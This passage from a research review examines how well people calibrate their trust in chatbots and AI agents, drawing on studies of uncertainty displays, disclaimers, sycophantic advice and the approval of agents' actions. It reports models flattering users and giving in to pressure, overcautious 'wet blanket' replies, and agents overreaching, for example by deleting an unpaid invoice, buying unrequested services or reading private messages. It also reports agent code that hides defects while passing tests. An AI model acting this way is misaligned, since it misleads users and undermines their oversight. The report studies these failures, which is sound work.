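The table applies this to four imaginary models.

| | Guesses on 59% of the rest | Guesses on 11% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer 80% of questions | 13% of answers wrong | 3% of answers wrong |
| Can answer 40% of questions | 47% of answers wrong | 14% of answers wrong |

The model that can answer 80 per cent of questions and often guesses at the rest answers about twice as many questions as the one that can answer 40 per cent and seldom guesses, and its answers are about as reliable. Comparing only their guessing rates would make the first model look far worse.

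The guessing rate matters most on obscure subjects. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could each correctly answer 20 per cent of the questions about some little-known subject, and guessed at the same rates as in the test. About 70 per cent of Astra's answers would be wrong, compared with 14 per cent of Argon's. Someone who has used Argon for months may have learned, correctly, that when it gives an answer, the answer is probably right. If she switches to Astra, she has to unlearn this, but nothing in the text of the answers will prompt her to. On common subjects, where both models can answer nearly everything, switching would hardly matter.

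A chatbot's error rate doesn't show why its answers were wrong. A false fact that the model learned from its training data counts the same as one it made up, and a lucky guess counts as a right answer. A chatbot that searches the web may do much better than the same model answering from memory, or it may repeat an error it finds there.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot could help its users by stating how uncertain each answer is. It can do so in words, with a label such as "low confidence", as a percentage, or by marking the doubtful parts. This can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the stated confidence is usually higher for right answers and users understand it.

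Warren and colleagues tested confidence shown through labels, percentages and wording, assigning high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The confidence shown changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and it affected right and wrong answers alike. An unreliable display would therefore raise or lower trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

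People trusted percentages slightly less than labels and disagreed about what the percentages meant. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during one interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

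A chatbot's wording can help people judge its answers when it reflects the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Mark Steyvers, who led *What large language models know and what people think they know*, describes two gaps (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think models know. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This is evidence that people became better at judging which answers were accurate, but not that they acted differently as a result.

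*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty work better. Its 192 participants each judged eight answers to hard medical questions, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words.

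| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The score for the whole answer may have made them worse at it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Highlighting words made people accept about 6 per cent more of both the right and the wrong answers.

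Scores for reasoning steps hardly changed which answers people accepted, but they reduced checking. When shown the scores, participants opened a link in 31.8 per cent of cases, compared with 55.7 per cent without a display, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it instead of consulting other sources. Relying on the diagram would save time without loss if the scores were accurate. But language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases in the experiment.

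Another weakness of highlighting is that it usually shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" when the fact is not in doubt, and it can give a high probability to a false date. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so displays based on better estimates might help more.

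### Explanations, sources and verification tools

An explanation gives a reader more to check, but it also makes an answer longer and more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A warning lowers reliance on both, but neither effect means that readers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations can still help a reader who looks for contradictions in them.

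Sources worked better in the same experiment, where participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources. This suggests that sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, plausibly because they could compare the answer with a text the chatbot did not write. The benefit depends on people opening the sources. Of 1,000 American AI users in Warren and colleagues' survey, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. They most often looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave, or checked what other internet users had said.

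Checking an answer does not guarantee a right conclusion. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they had checked carefully through web searches and felt very confident, but they got only half of the questions right. Medical sources can be hard for a lay person to interpret, and a search may bring up the same mistake that caused the model's error.

Liao and Sundar tested tools that make checking easier. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click one. The rest had none of these. The icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

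People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the tool may not fully explain their lower trust. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so Liao and Sundar's results can't show whether the tool presented good evidence, which would lower trust only in false answers, or merely aroused suspicion, which would lower trust in true answers as well. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants true answers to verify.

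### Disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had deliberately made either correct or incorrect.

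One group saw plain advice, a second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted. The last group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table gives the results for the reasoning questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken | Difference in points |
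|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mostly lowered reliance overall, since participants took much less of both the right and the wrong advice. The disclaimer seems to have helped participants tell right advice from wrong. It was the only remedy that significantly raised Bo and colleagues' combined measure, the rate of taking right advice divided by the rate of taking wrong advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

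That result is weaker than it looks. Bo and colleagues compared three remedies with plain advice, once on the reasoning questions and under three definitions of reliance on the jars. Of these 12 comparisons of the combined measure, only this one was significant. If no remedy had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result. An identical reminder on every answer also can't show which answers are wrong. It could only prompt people to think for themselves, and Bo and colleagues expect them to stop noticing it over time. The failure of the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment is another reason for doubt.

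Bo and colleagues left out factual questions because people can't reason their way to a fact they don't know. Their remedies may work less well on such questions, where thinking harder helps only people who already know something relevant.

### Cognitive forcing

Leaving the answer implicit is a form of cognitive forcing, because people have to do some of the thinking before they can use the advice. On the reasoning questions, it reduced how often people took wrong advice by 19 points and right advice by 8, although the smaller fall could be due to chance. On the jars, participants had to complete the last step of a calculation, and many ignored the advice instead. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, they relied on 67 per cent of the good advice, down from 91 per cent, and 57 per cent of the bad, down from 85 per cent. This was mainly a fall in overall reliance, and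 people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first answer.

The more familiar kind of cognitive forcing makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, including those given plain advice, so the experiment can't show how much this helps. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of predictions about arrests, answering first did not improve discrimination.

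The value of answering first probably depends on how much the person knows. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least confident in their first answers adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those who were most confident. Answering first thus shows people how sure they were before they saw the chatbot's answer, which they can't learn from its text. A keen gardener who would have said to water a snake plant sparingly has a reason to doubt a chatbot that recommends watering it every day. Someone who has never heard of labetalol can only guess at a dose, and her guess gives her no reason to doubt any answer.

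Even people with some knowledge can be confident for the wrong reasons. On the reasoning questions, participants in Bo and colleagues' study gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

The largest improvement in discrimination came from combining rewards with feedback, in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants followed slightly more of the assistant's right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones, though they still followed 57.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Because they received both the reward and the feedback, it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Feedback would have shown them that the assistant was often wrong, and perhaps also that the tempting answer to these puzzles was usually wrong.

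People respond strongly to learning whether an answer they have read was right. When Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The larger drop makes sense if people expected the chatbot to be right, because an error is then more surprising and more informative. Outside an experiment, nobody marks a chatbot's answers, but users can get some of the same feedback by looking up a few answers in each subject they ask about, including some that seemed obviously right.

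## Advice on questions with no agreed right answer

A person can look up whether a chatbot's answer about a snake plant was right, but not whether to forgive a sister, leave a job or lend a brother £8,000. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's Claude models and found that in roughly 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health, work, relationships or money. Calibrated trust should match how well a system does what a person needs, but when a question has no agreed right answer, it is unclear what trust should match.

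### Small worlds and large worlds

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibration too broadly. They use a distinction between small-world and large-world problems that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small-world problem, a person can list her options, the ways things might turn out and the consequences of each. She may not know the probabilities, but she could learn them with more information. Irene faces a small-world problem when she decides whether to check a draft, because the draft is either right or wrong and she either checks it or sends it. In a large-world problem, nobody can complete the list, because some possibilities and consequences are unknowable. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the usual theory of maximising expected utility to such problems.

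Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but that doesn't show she made a good decision. She could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

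The argument rests on three things that calibration requires:

- **A standard of correctness.** To say that someone trusted advice too much, a researcher must know how good the advice was. A map shows which path is shorter, but nothing shows which one would have spared the hiker an injury.
- **A stable reference point.** A path stays the same length while the hiker consults the tool. But people often work out what they want while they are deciding, and an AI adviser can influence them. Suppose Irene wants to protect her savings, but after an hour with her assistant she mostly wants to support her brother. Advice to lend him the money now looks better, by a standard that the conversation helped to create.
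- **A fixed set of options and aims.** If a researcher asks only whether Irene should trust the advice to lend £8,000, he leaves out the possibility of lending £2,000 first and seeing what happens.

Many real decisions lack at least one of these. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibration is useful for small-world problems but fails as a general standard for AI advice. They add that many experiments hide the difficulty by turning a large-world problem into a small one. Instead of following an AI's recommendation, people can also deal with uncertainty by adopting a rule or proceeding in small steps. An AI could help them choose between these methods or work out what matters to them, but a study that records only whether they accept a recommendation would miss this help.

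Benk and Sokol prefer to judge a decision by how someone reached it, but they admit most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. They also reject the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics, because the benchmark of an ideal decision-maker assumes the options and values are already settled.

### Testing how an adviser behaves

The argument is convincing against scoring advice by its results, but people can also have expectations about an adviser's conduct. Irene can't know how the restaurant will do, but she can expect her assistant to get the facts about loans right and mention the risks. She can be right or wrong to expect this. People judge solicitors and friends in much the same way. Her trust in the advice is calibrated if it matches how reliably the assistant behaves like a good adviser.

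Researchers can test whether an adviser is honest and balanced without knowing the best decision. To test honesty, they can check what it says about the facts involved, such as what happens to a loan if the borrower goes bankrupt. An adviser can also be dishonest about how much it knows. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side, which is overconfident even if it's true. To test balance, researchers can count the arguments an adviser gives for and against the option its user prefers.

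The reversed-viewpoint test checks whether an assistant would have given the same advice if the user had held the opposite view or been the other person in a quarrel. If an assistant tells Irene that her brother was entirely to blame, and tells him that she was, at least one answer is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing who was to blame.

The test targets sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts justify. Sycophancy makes an adviser's support less informative. Suppose Irene thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she was right in a quarrel. If her assistant supports people in 90 per cent of the quarrels where they are right and 70 per cent of those where they are wrong, its support should raise her estimate only to 56 per cent. If the second figure were 20 per cent instead, its support should raise her estimate to 82 per cent.

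An adviser that tells everyone to apologise can pass the reversed-viewpoint test and still be bad. An adviser can also fail the test for a good reason, because a person's leaning may show what she wants, and someone drawn to a secure job may need different advice from someone drawn to a risky one. The test is therefore most useful for questions of fact and blame, where the answer shouldn't depend on who asks. None of these tests fully resolves the objection about a stable reference point. A record of what Irene wanted before the conversation could show that her wishes had changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

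### Advice about quarrels

The best-known experiments on sycophantic advice concern quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and ran two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

Researchers gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

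The figure of 51 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Every poster was at fault and the models could give only a verdict, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with about half of them. To show that models favour the user, researchers also need to test quarrels where the user was right, or the same quarrel told from the other side. The results on general advice are stronger evidence, because the models endorsed what people had done or planned to do much more often than human advisers, who did so in 39 per cent of cases.

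In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read an AI answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In another, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how those who got the sycophantic answer or chatbot differed from the rest.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
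|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, on a 7-point scale | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends, on a 7-point scale | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

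In the imagined quarrels, people put more trust in the answer that was worse by the forum's standard. The results for real quarrels are harder to interpret because the sycophantic chatbot was not compared with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. The experiment also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot left anyone worse off than thinking alone would have. The researchers tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval.

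In the third experiment, 801 people read the same kinds of answer, but the researchers told some that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, yet it changed their views of the quarrel just as much.

### Approval and accuracy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and the others were told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. The table shows how they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, and when the researchers described 1,591 quarrels from both sides.

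| Version | Right answers after pressure | Quarrels where it told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Sometimes neither side of a quarrel is at fault, so the last column doesn't give error rates. But every version judged the same quarrels, so the rise from 19.4 to 62.7 per cent must come from the instructions.

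In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. They gave the objective version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline version, which had no special instructions. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The objective version lowered people's confidence in their opinions in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the baseline. Ratings of the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly from those of the baseline, although the sycophantic version gave in to pressure far more often.

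This does not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw the factual tests and couldn't know which version was more accurate. The instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement.

Even so, reported trust is a poor measure of the quality of advice. Trust may rise after an update because the advice improved, the tone became warmer, or the model started to agree with everyone. A study that only asked people how much they trusted these four versions would have ranked the most reliable one last or close to it. Researchers need to measure the adviser's conduct separately, with a test such as the reversed-viewpoint test, to find out whether trust corresponds to it.

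### Why agreement makes people surer

Even a perfectly logical person can become more confident from sycophantic advice without getting nearer the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for someone who tells a chatbot what she believes and gets back examples of what she would expect to see if she were right. She mistakes them for independent evidence and updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

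new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose 100 people know the same facts about a man who wants a loan, and each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he will repay it. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the probability that someone states a belief matches how likely they think it is, so 60 tell the chatbot that he will repay and 40 that he won't. The chatbot gives each person three reasons for the belief they stated, and each reason seems four times as likely to come up if the belief is true as if it is false. The 60 become 99 per cent sure that he will repay, and the 40 become 98 per cent sure that he won't. Everyone is now nearly certain without having learned anything about the man, though the group's average estimate is still about 60 per cent.

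Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. The table shows four of the five conditions.

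| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that obey the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot given no instructions about how to choose had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Confidence fell sharply among participants given random sequences, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong. Number puzzles are very different from questions about family loans, but they have a right answer, so researchers can see when people become more confident without becoming more correct.

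### Whether people allow for flattery

The proof assumes that people don't know the chatbot is selecting evidence to suit them. Someone who expects flattery can discount it, as people do with a friend who likes every plan. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found signs that people discount flattery from chatbots. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest savings. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, talked to a more sycophantic version, or decided without AI.

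The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. It still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap without AI. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that such a chatbot would drive these people further apart. With the more sycophantic version, 77 per cent of the arguments were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the arguments and allow for the amount of flattery they are used to, but not for an unexpected increase.

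Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Like the ratings in Naveed and Fain's study, this suggests that current models already flatter people about as much as people like. It also counts against Cheng and colleagues' fear that users will keep rewarding sycophancy, at least beyond the present level.

These results are only partly reassuring about quarrels. The ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer, but on the others nobody can say whether moving closer together was an improvement. Most of the 30 decisions were also small-world problems, on which the chatbot could have as much information as the participant. In a quarrel it has only one side's account, so it has fewer facts with which to correct the user. An experiment on real quarrels that included a group without AI would be a better guide. It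 would also have to last more than one sitting to show the effects of attachment that builds up over weeks of use.

### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran a reversed-viewpoint test on 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading chatbots of September 2026. They sent each model two messages about each of the 30 decisions, one leaning each way. Every model gave more arguments, on average, for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. By contrast, Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports a Stanford study in which three known weaknesses of language models, including agreeing with users, had grown worse over time.

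Developers' figures look better, partly because they measure something else. Anthropic used an automatic grader to judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. An answer can meet these criteria and still give more arguments for the user's plan than against it, so a low rate does not rule out the lean that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

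Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user didn't. If Irene objects to her assistant's advice and it changes its answer, she should check whether she gave it a new fact or only repeated her view. If she only repeated her view, she should trust the second answer less than the first.

To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic collected the ways people push back and used them to write artificial training conversations about relationships. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The researchers then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older ones had already been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement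 came from this training, because much else changed between the two models.

OpenAI had also reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Efforts to reduce it can go too far. Anthropic found much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. An assistant that discouraged whatever its users proposed would fail the reversed-viewpoint test as badly as one that flattered them, because its advice would still depend on what they wanted to do.

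## Approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. An agent acts by itself, so the person in charge of it has to catch its mistakes before a step goes ahead, or find them afterwards while there is still time to put them right. She may have to trust it at three points:

- When she approves a plan, she expects the approach to be sound and the agent to keep to it.
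- When she approves a single action, she expects that step to be harmless and to be something she wanted.
- When she accepts finished work, she expects it to do what she asked, and expects that nothing went wrong along the way.

A mistake can be visible at one of these points and hidden at the others. When Irene's assistant cleared her inbox, a plan to delete old notifications would have looked sensible, and the tidy inbox looked fine afterwards. The mistake would have been visible only in the request to delete the unpaid invoice, one of several hundred requests. The same can happen in programming. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

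### Plans and single actions

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them.

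Part of the gap comes from what people are deciding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A plan is largely about what to do, which users have opinions on, whereas a single command is usually a detail they have already left to the agent. Users also see far fewer plans than commands.

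People may reject a plan as an ordinary step in agreeing on the work, without having found a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them very experienced, who described going over plans with an agent several times before letting it start, partly to save themselves reviewing and repairs later. One warned, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." Some of the 39 per cent were probably rejections of this kind.

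### Whether 97 per cent approval shows over-trust

An approval rate alone can't show whether people trust an agent too much, because it doesn't depend on which requests they approved. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous. One user rejects those 5 and 295 harmless requests that she doesn't want. Another rejects 300 harmless requests and approves all 5 dangerous ones. Both have approved 97 per cent of the requests. Someone who rejected only the dangerous requests would have a higher approval rate, 99.95 per cent.

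Dangerous requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through its service for developers were irreversible, and many of those, such as sending an email to a customer, may have been what the user wanted. But many Claude Code users had already told it to stop asking about routine commands, so the requests that still reached them were probably riskier than average. That makes the 97 per cent figure a little more worrying.

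To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research company, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

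The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests the more of them they see. Some of the fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who click through requests quickly could reach their fiftieth sooner. If the testers rejected ordinary requests as often as Claude Code's users do, about 3 per cent of the time, they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones after 50 requests.

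These figures may not apply directly to people at work. Anthropic published them to justify replacing human approval with the automatic check as the default in its product. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. Many may have clicked "approve" to get through a paid job, without believing anything in particular about the agent, so their over-reliance isn't good evidence of over-trust.

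The checking rule suggests why a sensible person might stop reading the requests. Suppose one request in 2,000 is dangerous, the damage would take 10 hours to repair, and reading a request properly takes 10 seconds. The average repair time is then 18 seconds per request. Reading is worthwhile for someone who catches 90 per cent of dangerous commands, because it saves about 16 seconds of repair time per request. Someone who catches only 13.6 per cent saves about 2.4 seconds, which is less than the time spent reading. But if the damage would take 100 hours to repair, even that person would save about 24 seconds and should read the requests.

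The 97 per cent approval rate is compatible with well-calibrated trust, though the experiment makes it unlikely that users read much before most of those approvals. The users most at fault are those who approve requests that could do serious, lasting damage as quickly as they approve the rest.

### How developers say they decide

Many developers say they take more care with risky requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so for unexpected requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful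 over time.

In the interviews, developers gave reasons for approving requests that have little to do with trust. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another approved many of them without much thought because of deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure rather than a preference, so a system shouldn't treat it as a reason to stop asking.

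Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of these approvals may be harmless, such as letting an agent use the internet unsupervised in a closed test environment. But 21 per cent said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely.

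Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless, but the result doesn't support the hope that warnings alone would make developers careful.

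### Approving an assistant's everyday actions

People outside the software industry may do better when they can understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language.

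One group of participants approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it, or have the assistant ask every time.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review first | Set rules in advance |
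|---|---|---|---|
| Requests each person saw, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules mostly used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much they blocked.

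People who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, far more than the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The plain language may have helped, but the sessions were also much shorter, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so people had frequent reminders to stay alert. The two studies also counted different things as mistakes. Most people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it. This counted as missed overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it.

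The groups are also not fully comparable, because Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited some only for the group that set rules. The higher approval rate in that group may also depend on which requests its rules sent back. The result is a reason not to assume that rules protect people better, but it doesn't prove that they protect people less.

### Accepting finished work

Someone who lets an agent work on its own can still inspect the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programmers do this. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. The instructions explained that passing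 the tests didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in code that still had the defect as in code they had fixed.

One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Low effort could explain why people missed defects, and it might be a reasonable choice outside an experiment. But it doesn't explain their confidence, because a person who has decided not to check thoroughly should be less sure that the work is right. The confidence ratings are direct evidence of over-trust because, unlike the approvals in Anthropic's test, they show what people expected of the finished work.

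Most participants did try to check. The table follows the 71 tasks from the first extra check to the repair.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

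Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly. When they missed a defect, it was most often because they had checked something that wasn't relevant to it. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. It helps to ask what result would show that the code is wrong, which many participants never did.

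Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking for longer probably helped, but fixing a defect after noticing it also takes time. The difference therefore doesn't show that participants who missed the defect would have noticed it with another five minutes.

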